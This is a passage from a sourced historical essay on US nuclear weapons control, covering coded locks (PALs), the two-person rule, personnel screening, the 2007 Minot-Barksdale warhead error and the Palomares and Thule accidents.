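In the executive branch, the Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961) prepared a Top Secret appraisal of the committee's report. The public heard about the tour some years later, in press articles such as *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads* (1965), which noted that the report was still top secret. According to the article, the administration had adopted two of the report's main recommendations, including the removal of the Jupiters.

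The proposal for coded locks predated the Goldsboro crash, though some accounts treat the locks as a response to it. The proposal grew out of worries that people might use the weapons without authorization. The committee finished its tour in December 1960, and Los Alamos sent the AEC a memo by Agnew describing a prototype on January 5, 1961. The B-52 broke up on January 24, and Kennedy's order came after that.

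### Wiesner's memo and Kennedy's order

Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what locks were available and what they would cost. Wiesner replied in a memo on May 29, 1962, and Kennedy attached it to the order that followed, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

Wiesner listed four purposes for a lock, from easiest to hardest to achieve. It might stop a single deranged person, or satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control. It might keep American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during a crisis or battle. Or it might make weapons useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized them. He thought existing measures already dealt, at least in part, with the deranged individual. Nothing available could fully deal with seizure. That would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone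 tried to bypass the lock.

Wiesner took the best existing equipment and asked how quickly the AEC could install it, without choosing among these objectives. For most aircraft bombs and longer-range missile warheads, the AEC recommended an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so for the time being technicians would fit a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and eight-inch artillery shells, would go into safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, which was particularly difficult to secure because it was so small and likely to be so close to the front.

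He then priced five programs, each wider than the one before:

| Weapons that would get locks | Estimated completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert (four per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
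| All weapons assigned to allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| The same, plus weapons of US forces committed to NATO, except those on US delivery systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| The same, plus those US weapons in Britain and bombs for US carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy signed the order on June 6 and chose the widest program. He told the secretary of defense to submit a schedule and to consult the secretary of state about the political problems of having weapons assigned to both American and allied forces. He also told the AEC to study more advanced locks "on an urgent basis."

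The order did not state an objective either, and people still disagree about what the locks were for. Bellovin argues that they were meant to protect weapons from capture and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. He is partly right, since the order covered no missiles or bombers based in the United States. But Wiesner explicitly included American forces among those who might use a weapon without authority. The costs also suggest that American forces were a concern. Locks for every allied weapon came to $10.2 million, so the remaining $13.2 million, more than half the total, paid for locks on weapons held by American units.

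An earlier released copy of the White House memo left out the cheapest program, which named Italy and Turkey, and several lines next to Wiesner's remark about "the limitations of this equipment." For years, readers of that copy could see that Kennedy's adviser had reservations about the locks, but not what they were.

### From combination locks to coded switches

The first locks were mechanical combination locks. Depending on the weapon, they covered a socket, blocked the space for a missing part, or prevented access to the arming mechanism. Later versions let two people each hold half the combination, so that neither could open the lock alone.

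Agnew's prototype of the electromechanical lock had a small receiver deep inside the weapon that kept the arming circuits open until it received the right signal through a cable. Without that signal, the weapon would not arm, even if a person did everything else correctly, from setting the cockpit switches to dropping the bomb at the right height.

Engineers labeled successive lock designs by letter. Category A, for missiles, took a four-digit code that the crew entered with a portable device. Category B was for bombs and let the crew enter the code from the cockpit. Category D accepted several six-digit codes, so one message could unlock only a chosen group of weapons. Some of its codes were reserved for training or for disabling a weapon. Category F uses a twelve-digit code.

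A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values and a six-digit code has a million, but a longer code gives little protection if a thief can keep guessing. Later locks therefore limited the number of tries. If a lock allowed ten guesses at a six-digit code, for example, a thief guessing at random would have one chance in 100,000. After too many wrong codes, the newer weapons disable themselves permanently, and the weapons plant has to rebuild them.

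Designers also expected someone to try to bypass the lock instead of guessing the code. In 1961, engineers at Livermore began work on a weapon that would ruin itself if anyone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown it could be done. Wiesner had thought this feature necessary to protect against seizure, and weapons with Category D and Category F locks later included it. Most of the weapons that Kennedy ordered locked in 1962 would not have it for years.

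### The case against the locks

Military commanders disliked the locks from the start. At the September 1962 hearing, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs and soon to be NATO's commander, accepted that a lock was useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But he warned that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device that someone had rushed through. He expected communications to be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and he did not want American units to be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the code.

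Wiesner had considered this. He wrote that the equipment was too simple to reduce the weapons' inherent reliability, and he believed this was by then generally agreed. He conceded that a weapon would not work if the code never arrived, but called this a problem of communication and management. The two men were measuring different things. Suppose that 95 percent of weapons work when a crew fires them, but the code reaches only 80 percent of the crews. Then about 76 percent of the weapons will work when ordered, even if no lock ever breaks. A PAL protects the "never" half of the always/never requirement, and how much it weakens the "always" half depends mostly on the radios and headquarters that carry the code.

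Wiesner's solution was to let someone closer to the weapon hold the code. He wrote that any level of command could hold it, including the American custodial officer at the site, and that the weapon would then be exactly as ready as it had been without a lock. This made the locks easier to accept, because a commander could always restore that readiness. It also meant that a locked weapon could be under no tighter control than before.

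The Joint Committee, which had asked for the locks, thought Kennedy was going too far. Holifield wanted protection against saboteurs, spies and mutinous colonels in allied countries, and saw no reason to lock weapons on American ships. He told Lemnitzer that locking them might cause delay for no benefit. He and his colleagues also worried that the administration would put locks on everything before anyone had experience using them.

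The order was broad partly for diplomatic reasons. The White House, the Defense Department and the State Department had told the committee that the United States must keep its nuclear arrangements uniform across NATO. They had recently decided not to give two-stage weapons to allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert, and had then taken them away from American aircraft on the same duty. Putting locks on the weapons of both American and allied forces would similarly avoid insulting the allies by suggesting that Washington distrusted only them. Holifield called this idea "completely wrong," and Lemnitzer agreed that uniformity had not been a main principle of the alliance.

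According to *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025), senior generals also resisted because they thought Kennedy was too young, inexperienced and liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. Nothing Lemnitzer told the committee supports this, but a general would have been unlikely to complain about the president to members of Congress. Lemnitzer's worry about communications was justified either way, since the committee had found the bad telephone lines itself.

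According to Bellovin, the generals dropped their objections to the locks when they saw that the Army could then put nuclear weapons close to the West German border at less risk. Commanders wanted weapons there, but Soviet troops might overrun them in the first hours of a war, or a desperate junior officer might fire one without orders. A safety measure had again made a more exposed deployment acceptable. Sandia's engineers had argued in 1961 that this might happen.

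### Thirty-five years of installation

Wiesner had estimated that even the most urgent weapons would not all have locks until June 1963. The Cuban missile crisis came eight months earlier. Some American weapons in Europe had locks by then, but the Jupiters in Turkey, which were first on his list, did not. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's explicit permission. This was Agnew's instruction to the sentry on a larger scale, and it would work only if American soldiers reached the missiles in time.

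Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman, the long-range missile that the Air Force kept in silos in the United States. In August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off any decision on locks for the missile until officials had considered a feasibility study. The Air Force fitted coded controls to its missiles and bombers in the 1970s. By then, officials had begun to worry about their own personnel as well as allies and invaders.

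Installing locks in Europe also took longer than planned. In 1974, Bellovin writes, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks, and in one of those countries the army and the air force apparently confronted each other over American weapons. Holifield had imagined nearly this situation in 1960. The last unlocked weapons in Europe got locks around 1976. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons there still had mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap for weapons that could not yet take anything better.

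The Navy held out longest against PALs. Kennedy's order covered bombs for carrier aircraft in European waters, but the Navy's weapons at sea went without PALs for decades. The Navy had a reasonable case, since no foreign unit had custody of its weapons, a ship at sea is hard to capture, and a code might never reach a submarine hiding from the enemy. Launching a submarine's missiles also required several keys and much of the crew. That procedure guards well against one or two disloyal officers, but it would not stop a crew that acted together. By 1997 the Navy had added a coded control to its submarine missiles.

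### Eight zeros

The best-known story about these locks comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading expert on nuclear command. He wrote that Strategic Air Command set the code to 00000000 at every Minuteman silo because it feared the codes would not be available when it needed them, and that it left the code unchanged until 1977. If he was right, the Air Force installed the locks that the government had demanded but deliberately set them to a code that would keep nobody out.

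Bellovin objected in 2004 that Blair had confused two devices. A PAL is part of the nuclear weapon itself, behind a tamper-resistant barrier. The Minuteman had a "use control" system, which controls whether the missile can be launched. If thieves had taken the warhead off a Minuteman, the launch code would not have affected whether they could detonate it. The zeros are therefore not evidence that anyone defeated the locks on weapons in Europe, although popular versions of the story tend to imply it.

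He did not dispute that the codes were set to zeros. He found this unsurprising because the Pentagon was so worried that a malfunction might prevent a launch, and he thought Blair had been right about the danger and the Pentagon wrong. But his only evidence for the zeros was Blair, whom he called "very well respected." The dates are also uncertain. Bellovin's lecture implies that the coded controls were in place, set to zeros, by 1974, but in another account the Air Force installed them only in 1976 or 1977. The two accounts could agree if the earlier date is for the hardware and the later one is for the first real codes. A declassified order or maintenance record would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

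The story is still troubling despite the distinction between the devices. According to Bellovin's later account, the coded controls on domestic missiles were meant to restrain launch crews, whose only other constraint was that two officers had to turn their keys together. A code that every crew member knew would not have restrained them. Bellovin credits Blair with taking the matter to Congress, after which the Air Force began to use real codes.

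Setting every code to zero was an extreme form of an option Wiesner had described in 1962, when he wrote that the code could be given to the officer beside the weapon to restore the old state of readiness. Whoever chooses and distributes the codes decides how much a lock restrains anyone, and for the Minuteman that was the command that most wanted the missiles ready.

Even genuine codes could not restrain the people who held them. On the missiles, senior officers had access to the codes, so the locks restrained the lieutenants in the silos more than the generals above them. General Power ran Strategic Air Command when Kennedy signed his order, and one of his subordinates worried about him. Bellovin quotes the subordinate's recollection that Power "was not stable" and had the power to do a lot of things.

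### Sharing the locks with rivals

An unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States had an interest in Soviet locks too. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has compared several cases in which American officials considered helping other nuclear powers lock their weapons. He found that they shared the basic concept of the lock with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963 but later withheld more complex technology from China and Pakistan.

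Telling even the most dangerous adversary, the Soviet Union, that a coded switch can block a weapon's arming circuit gave away very little, because Soviet engineers could build their own switch and put it in their own bombs. Explaining a modern lock can reveal much more, because the lock is so much a part of the weapon that a full explanation may mean explaining how the weapon works. The recipient also takes a risk, since it has to show foreigners something of its own designs and trust that the lock contains no hidden way to disable its arsenal. Sandia's engineers had worried in 1961 that an enemy might interfere with coded switches in American weapons, and a government that received such switches from abroad would have had more reason to worry.

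Bellovin dates the American offer to 1971 and reports that the Soviets turned it down, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people." The Soviets divided control among the military, the KGB (the security service) and a political officer. His date and Ding's can both be right if Americans explained the idea in the early 1960s and offered the technology a decade later. If Ding's dates are right, the United States was describing the locks to its main enemy while many of its own weapons in Europe still lacked them.

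### What a code cannot stop

At Goldsboro, a PAL in Weapon 1 would have added one more open switch to the arming circuit, which might have helped. But it would not have made the bomb safe, because the PAL's designers built it to stop a person without the code, not to stay open while a disintegrating airframe tore the wiring apart or a fuel fire melted the insulation.

The PAL might not even have been locked, because bombers on alert have to be ready to attack. On the later B-1, the Air Force unlocked the PALs before takeoff, and a separate coded control kept the crew from releasing the weapons without an authorization code. That control protected against a disloyal crew, but if the aircraft crashed, the PALs would already be unlocked.

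A code also cannot keep high explosive from burning or detonating, so a PAL would not have affected the explosion in the Texas fire. A bomb with a coded switch could still have an old electrical system that a fuel fire might short-circuit, and the Air Force kept loading such bombs onto aircraft full of fuel. Elliott's *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (2005) lists PALs as one technology among several, alongside electrical systems that isolate the detonators in an accident, explosives that are harder to set off, and plutonium cores that can survive a fire. People who now ask for "a permissive action link for AI" are invoking a device that checks a person's authority but does not protect against a malfunctioning machine.

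## The two-person rule and the screening of personnel

The two-person rule was the main safeguard against mistakes and misconduct by the people who held the codes and the crews who moved, opened and repaired the weapons. Under the rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or carry out a critical step alone. Each person must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. A guard without technical training can't serve as the second person on a repair, because he can't tell whether the technician is connecting the right cable.

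According to the National Security Archive, General Power's letter of February 1959 described an accidental detonation as very unlikely, partly because of the controls in SAC's cockpits and partly because of this rule, which he called the "Two-Man Policy." He wanted safety balanced against quick reaction. The policy probably bothered him less than the lanyards did, since a bomber already carried several men and having one watch another took almost no time.

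In the same month, Carlson's safety survey at Sandia proposed relying less on people. Carlson wanted weapons that could resist "gross human misconduct, sabotage, and impulsive or psychotic actions," and he favored a "wooden" bomb, sealed and tamper-proof, that would give crews little reason to work inside it. The Air Force was planning to keep the T-249 cockpit control locked. Another idea was to put a "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm, so that anyone else in the compartment would notice if someone broke the glass to reach it.

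### Acting together and watching each other

Arming a bomb from a B-52's cockpit took two men, the pilot to operate the readiness switch and the navigator to operate the T-249. Minuteman launch crews likewise used two keys, and the key switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. Critics later reported that one person could still defeat the two-key arrangement.

Maintenance teams used the rule differently. *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* (Raaberg, 2007) describes the Air Force's procedure for opening a storage shelter. The inside of the shelter is a "no-lone zone." One team member, the sole vouching authority, controls the only entrance, admits only authorized people and keeps count of them. The first two people go in together and check every missile before any other work starts.

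The two-person rule protects much better against an unauthorized launch than against a careless inspection. A launch requires two keys, so the second officer can prevent it by doing nothing. During an inspection in a shelter, the second person can stop a mistake only by noticing it and objecting.

### Screening the people

The two-person rule offers little protection if both people are unreliable, so in the early 1960s the Defense Department set up the Personnel Reliability Program to decide who could work with the weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, counts about 66,500 people in the program in 1990, including 1,800 civilians. Candidates went through a security investigation, a review of their physical and mental health, and an interview with the officer who would certify them. Superiors had to keep evaluating those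 who were certified for as long as they stayed in the job.

Over several years, the military permanently removed less than 4 percent of the people in the program annually. At the program's 1990 size, that would be at most about 2,660 people. GAO lists the reasons as substance abuse, negligence, conviction for a serious offense, and poor physical or mental condition, but doesn't give the number of removals for each. Commanders could also suspend people temporarily, and the program encouraged people to step aside if stress or illness might affect their judgment.

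The removals could reflect vigilance or weak initial screening, since everyone removed had already passed that screening. Either way, many of those removed must have worked with nuclear weapons for some time before anyone acted. If the average delay was six months, up to 2 percent of the people on duty at any moment would have been unfit in some way, though not necessarily dangerous. At that 2 percent rate, if commanders paired people at random, both members would be unfit in about one pair in 2,500.

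The auditors visited four sites and found the standards loose. At one, 6 of the 54 personnel files they examined recorded drug use before service. One of these people had admitted using marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school, according to the medical file. The files did not include the certifying officers' reasons for accepting these people, and the rules at the time gave the officers little guidance. A draft revision set a limit of six uses. The services also had different rules for repeating background investigations. The Army repeated them every five years for everyone in critical positions, which involved both access to the weapons and technical knowledge of them. The Air Force did so only for military personnel in those positions, and the Navy had no such requirement.

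A worse problem was that colleagues rarely reported each other. A senior Pentagon official told the auditors that supervisors seldom learned of trouble from such reports, and the existing directive did not require colleagues to make them. In one Navy case, a man killed himself on guard duty after talking to fellow servicemen about suicide and reincarnation. They had said nothing because he was always "joking around." In another, a man's peers knew that he carried an unauthorized handgun, drank heavily and talked about having no problem with killing. None of this reached his supervisors, and he killed three people and then himself. The Navy concluded that its continuing evaluation had clearly failed.

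The two-person rule depends on the same colleagues, so these cases matter for it too. A man who won't report a friend's drinking may not report a skipped step either. The 1992 draft directive was meant to change this by requiring colleagues to report and by treating silence as a possible sign that the person who stayed silent was unreliable too.

The program continues today. Everyone selected for it faces drug testing, and people in some command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). The Energy Department runs a parallel program for its own staff. Its *What Is the HRP?* lists a psychological interview at each certification and a written test at least every three years.

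### How much a second person adds

Suppose each person fails to catch a particular mistake one time in 100. If two people's failures are independent, both will miss it one time in 10,000, so adding the second person makes a miss 100 times less likely.

Now suppose that a tenth of each person's failures have a common cause, such as bad training or a wrong schedule entry that both people trust. This common cause makes both fail one time in 1,000. Each also fails for separate reasons 9 times in 1,000, and these failures coincide about 81 times in a million. The total is about 1,081 joint failures in a million, or roughly one in 900. Adding the second person therefore reduces failures by a factor of about nine, rather than the factor of 100 expected if all their failures were independent.

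Adding more checkers barely helps if they share a common cause of failure. Four independent checkers would all miss the mistake only once in 100 million times, but four with the same common cause would all miss it about once in 1,000 times, hardly better than two. To do better, an organization has to remove the common cause, for example by training the checkers separately or giving them different sources of information.

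Deliberate misconduct is harder to quantify because a disloyal person may be able to recruit, deceive or threaten their partner, and so doesn't need to be paired with another disloyal person by chance.

### Can more guards make a site less secure?

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to add guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire in three ways. First, each new guard might be an insider who helps the attackers, and one insider can defeat a whole team. Second, guards may shirk because they expect someone else to do the work. Third, people who feel safer may take more risks, as when coded locks made it more acceptable to keep weapons near the West German border.

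In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect each other's performance and added other concerns. After September 11, some nuclear power plants apparently met new security requirements by working their guards longer hours, and hurried hiring could weaken background checks. But he objected that Sagan had shown only that extra guards might reduce security, since there was no public data on how strong these effects were.

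He illustrated this with Sagan's own model of shirking. In the model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 percent, or by 5 percent, of whatever it was before. If the team succeeds whenever at least one guard does, its chances of success are as follows:

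| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: reduce by 15 percent | Bunn: reduce by 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version leads to collapse at six guards. Bunn found this implausible because many facilities around the world use large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think the guards are useless. Even in Sagan's version, the second guard helps. The shirking argument is therefore a reason to limit the number of people, but not to abandon the two-person rule.

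Bunn also thought a larger guard force could cope better with an insider. One traitor is a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers, but probably not among twenty. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule to its own critical tasks. He noted that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. He recommended measuring these effects in mock attacks, though he recognized that guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

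In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three hypotheses by simulating a simple security system and found support for two, including the one about common failures. The simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but data about real guards are still missing.

### Six warheads from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007, the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Technicians replaced the nuclear warheads with inert payloads, and B-52s then carried the missiles south on pylons, racks that hold six missiles under each wing. On August 30, despite several layers of checks, a B-52 took off with one pylon of inert missiles and one whose six missiles still had their warheads.

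The mistake began when someone at Minot changed the schedule, replacing one of the two planned pylons with another whose missiles had parts that would expire sooner. The change went into a detailed job list but not into the slides the supervisors worked from. Technicians therefore prepared the substitute, but the handling team went to fetch the original.

Missiles with live and inert payloads look the same from outside, so a person has to shine a flashlight into a small window and read a label to tell them apart. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a Pentagon advisory panel led by retired general Larry Welch, found that four groups should have checked the payloads before takeoff. General Raaberg, who led the Air Force's own investigation, identified a fifth missed opportunity in the control center that authorized the move.

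| Who should have checked | What they did |
|---|---|
| Team opening the shelter | Did not properly check the missiles on the live pylon |
| Tow crew | Hitched up the trailer without confirming the payload |
| Munitions controller | Approved the move without looking up the pylon in the tracking software |
| Aircraft crew chief | Accepted the missiles without checking the payloads |
| Radar navigator | Checked one missile, on the inert pylon |

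At least five people failed to make a required check: two sergeants and a driver on the handling team, the controller, and the navigator. An exact count isn't possible because the names are blacked out in Raaberg's report and some people had more than one role. The crew chief may be a sixth. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the Air Force, disagree with Welch's panel about him, arguing that no technical order required him to check a load that everyone expected to be non-nuclear.

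The team opened the shelter at 8:49 a.m. on August 29 and towed the live pylon out at 9:12. Checking the missiles in a shelter should take about 45 minutes, according to the Defense Science Board, but crews habitually hitched up the trailer during the check. The other pylon had paper signs on both sides marking it as ready for the flight, and the live one had none. Raaberg called the team's failure to notice the difference "simply baffling."

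One person noticed the mistake. While the team was at the shelters, a supervisor in weapons maintenance telephoned the handling section's deputy chief to say that the pylon had never been through her shop and was not ready. The deputy chief called the team, whose leader told him he was looking at the wrong schedule. He then checked another schedule and the notes on a whiteboard, which matched what the team leader had said, and let the move go ahead without calling the supervisor back. But the whiteboard notes came from a meeting that had used the faulty slides, so they repeated the same error.

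The aircrew that arrived the next morning had only one officer qualified to inspect the weapons, although procedures made both the radar navigator and the navigator responsible for inspecting nuclear missiles. The Barksdale squadron had sent the minimum crew because it was treating the trip as a delivery of inert hardware.

Spencer and colleagues report that after a flight of more than 1,400 miles, the bomber stood at Barksdale for nine hours without a nuclear guard. Nobody could apply the two-person rule because nobody knew the bomber was carrying nuclear weapons. A Barksdale handling crew finally found the warheads when it looked through the windows, as its checklist required. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Senator Carl Levin said that nobody had missed the warheads for over 36 hours.

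The four groups' failures are far more likely to have had a common cause than to be a coincidence. The crews all believed the missiles were inert and worked in units where skipping the check had become normal. The crew that found the warheads presumably believed the same thing, but it came from another base with stricter maintenance habits. Raaberg thought that Barksdale's maintenance staff would have caught Minot's scheduling error and that Minot's better-prepared aircrews would have caught the live missiles before takeoff, but the flight happened to combine Minot's maintenance staff with a Barksdale aircrew.

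Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell told the senators that there was "never any unsafe condition." The crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, and investigators found that nobody had compromised the codes. But in an emergency the crew could have jettisoned the missiles without knowing they contained plutonium.

The investigators disagreed about how widespread the problems were. Raaberg blamed poor training, discipline and leadership at the two bases, whereas Welch's panel described a decline throughout the Defense Department since the Cold War. Bomber units had once recorded serial numbers and signed a form each time weapons changed hands, but had stopped. Minot had reduced its markings for inert missiles from orange cones and several placards to sheets of paper. Storing live and inert missiles together was an older practice, however. Spencer and colleagues write that the Air Force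 prohibited it until at least 1992, but Raaberg found that SAC had regularly done it during the Cold War.

Screening had not kept weak performers away from the weapons either. Two months before the flight, a sergeant on the handling team had failed a surprise test that included the same missile check. Inspectors at Minot had found isolated faults over the years but no pattern that alarmed Raaberg. Welch told senators that the scope of the inspections had become "too thin," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. A few years later, Welch's board recommended fewer inspections of the nuclear units, as Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*.

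The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts, including Minot's wing commander, and temporarily took 90 people off nuclear duties. It had not planned to tell the public. An internal report included the words "No press interest anticipated." The story came out on September 5 only because service members leaked it to the *Military Times*.

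## Palomares 1966 and Thule 1968: accidents on foreign soil

The Air Force could hope to keep the Minot flight quiet because nothing fell off the aircraft and both bases were American. It could not hope to hide the accident of January 17, 1966, when four hydrogen bombs fell on and around a Spanish farming village in front of the people who lived there. Two years later, four more broke up on the ice off Greenland, which is Danish territory. Both bombers were on airborne alert, and the Pentagon stopped these flights before the end of 1968.

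### Four bombs over Palomares

The first bomber came from Seymour Johnson, the same base as the aircraft lost near Goldsboro five years earlier. It collided with its tanker at 31,000 feet over southeastern Spain in the last stages of hooking up to refuel. All four men on the tanker and three of the seven on the bomber died. Fishing boats picked up three of the survivors, and a local man drove the fourth to a clinic. *Palomares Summary Report* (Place, Cobb and Defferding, 1975), written by three officers for the Defense Nuclear Agency, describes burning wreckage falling into back yards and fields over several square miles. The wreckage injured nobody in Palomares, a village of about 2,000 people who lived mainly by growing tomatoes.

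| Bomb | Where searchers found it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near the beach, that evening | Slightly damaged, no contamination |
| 2 | About a mile west of the village, next morning | Part of the high explosive had gone off; crater 20 feet wide; parts up to 100 yards away |
| 3 | Inside the village, an hour later | High explosive had gone off; parts up to 500 yards away |
| 4 | On the seabed; raised on April 7 | Essentially intact, no contamination |

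Accounts differ on whether the high explosive detonated in two or three of the bombs. The National Security Archive has written that it was three. Place and colleagues give two, as does the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, the official list of accidents. Two must be right, because the first and fourth bombs were recovered in one piece.

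The two explosions scattered plutonium over houses and farmland. Lewis Strauss of the AEC had warned in 1958 that a crash might do this. More than 650 Americans were soon living in a tent camp nearby while they searched for the fourth bomb and cleaned up. They had trouble measuring the contamination because plutonium gives off alpha particles, which travel three or four centimeters in air and cannot pass through a blade of grass. An operator had to hold the detector almost against the ground, where stones and stubble could puncture its thin window. The instruments broke down so often that the Air Force sent for more from 23 sites on three continents. Major General Delmar Wilson, who ran the operation, admitted that the Air Force was unprepared for a plutonium accident in a remote part of a foreign country.

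The crews removed only some of the soil. According to the *Dossier Palomares 50 Aniversario* (2019), they watered farmland and plowed it to a depth of 30 centimeters where contamination was below 1.2 million becquerels per square meter (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). On rocky slopes, where they could not plow, they dug out some of the soil by hand where contamination exceeded 120,000 becquerels per square meter. They also hosed down roofs and walls. About 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation went to the United States in 4,810 barrels.

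Plowing reduced the plutonium at the surface, where wind could pick it up, but the plutonium stayed in Spain. Plowing also mixed a thin layer of dust into 3,000 cubic meters of soil per hectare, which made any later removal a much larger job.

The operation led to more deaths on February 12, when a transport aircraft bringing two buses and some lights for the camp crashed at Granada, killing its whole crew.

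### "The thing that is not a bomb"

President Johnson heard about the accident over breakfast and told the secretary of defense to do everything possible to find the bombs. The fourth bomb had come down offshore under its parachute. A Spanish fisherman who had seen it fall led the Navy to the right area, and a submersible spotted it on March 15. The Navy raised it from 2,850 feet eighty days after the crash, according to Brookings' *The Palomares "Broken Arrow", January 1966*.

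Press officers could not say what the ships were looking for, or confirm or deny that nuclear weapons were involved. When reporters pressed the Air Force, its spokesmen conceded that "the thing that is not a bomb" had not yet turned up. General Franco's dictatorship had asked the Americans to avoid the nuclear side of the accident because it did not want Spaniards to know that nuclear-armed bombers refueled above them.

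Villagers had watched the objects come down, and hundreds of airmen were walking the fields with radiation detectors, so the silence concealed very little and mainly left others to explain what had happened. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that interviews retired diplomats, an American diplomat recalls that Communist radio was broadcasting to the villagers and that he sent "endless cables" urging a more realistic press policy. The admiral in charge of the sea search wanted nothing to do with reporters, although the diplomat had pointed out to him that the only classified thing in the area was the bomb. Meanwhile, many people got their idea of the search from *Thunderball*, a James Bond film then in cinemas about stolen nuclear bombs hidden under the sea.

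The Pentagon revised its press policy and approved a news release on March 2, more than six weeks after the crash. Franco's controls lasted longer. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported on an exhibition that let Spaniards see pictures of the tent camp in their own country for the first time, 37 years after the crash.

Spain's government also refused to let nuclear-armed aircraft fly over the country again, calling such flights "out of the question" for the foreseeable future, according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013).

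### The crash at Thule and the Danish ban

On January 21, 1968, fire broke out aboard a B-52 over Greenland. The pilot headed for Thule, an American air base in the northwest, but smoke filled the cabin, the electrical power failed, and he ordered the crew to bail out. One of the seven men died. The empty aircraft hit the sea ice seven and a half miles from the base.

According to the official accident list, the fire destroyed all four bombs. *Editorial Note*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, gives a more exact account, in which the high explosive in all four bombs detonated and scattered radioactive debris across the ice. Over the next four months, crews removed about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water.

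This time the Pentagon announced within a day that the aircraft had carried nuclear weapons, adding that they were unarmed. The announcement embarrassed the Danish government, whose declared policy was to allow no nuclear weapons on its territory. The foreign minister said within hours that the policy covered Greenland and its airspace, and that his government assumed there were no nuclear-armed overflights. The prime minister then made a similar statement. Both noted that an American aircraft might have to land in Greenland in an emergency, which offered an innocent explanation for the crash.

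The explanation was wrong. The bomber was over Greenland on purpose, and an earlier Danish prime minister, H. C. Hansen, had known that such things might happen. In 1957 he gave the American ambassador a statement on nuclear weapons in Greenland and asked him to treat his copy as "purely personal." The National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"* calls this secret acquiescence and quotes a State Department view that the United States could do "almost anything, literally" it wanted there. The Office of the Historian's *Informal Record of Remarks* recounts that the arrangement was so private that when American officials needed the statement in January 1968, neither the department nor the embassy could find a copy.

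According to the National Security Archive, SAC had a standing arrangement to keep a B-52 over Thule at all times. A State Department (1968) telegram of January 27 understated the frequency of these flights, saying that the deterrent had required nuclear-armed flights over Greenland "from time to time."

Four months of negotiation followed. A State Department (1968) memo from February warned that the Danes "hold the strongest cards," because Washington wanted to keep its bases under a 1951 defense agreement and could not risk Denmark questioning it. The memo also noted that Danish policy was ambiguous, since Denmark wanted its territory free of nuclear weapons but relied on American ones for its security. Torben Ronne's *Note from the Danish Ambassador (Ronne) to Secretary of State Rusk* stated that no one could store nuclear weapons in Greenland or bring them into its air space. The United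 States tried to restore its old rights but had to accept that both storage and overflights would require prior consultation. Denmark then publicly repeated its ban, and Washington declined to comment.

In both countries, the secrecy served the host government as well as the United States. In Denmark, the secrecy lasted until the 1990s, when the Danish government commissioned a history that documented Hansen's role. Sri Lanka Guardian's *Greenland's Nuclear Secret* (2025) still presented the Danish consent as a revelation when the Archive released more documents in June 2025.

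### The supposedly missing bomb

Danish media reported as early as 1987 that one of the four bombs might be lying on the seabed, and former Thule workers repeated the claim in 2000. When the BBC revived it in November 2008, the Danish foreign minister asked for an independent study. The resulting study, *The Marshal's Baton* (Christensen 2009), examined 348 American documents, many with passages redacted.

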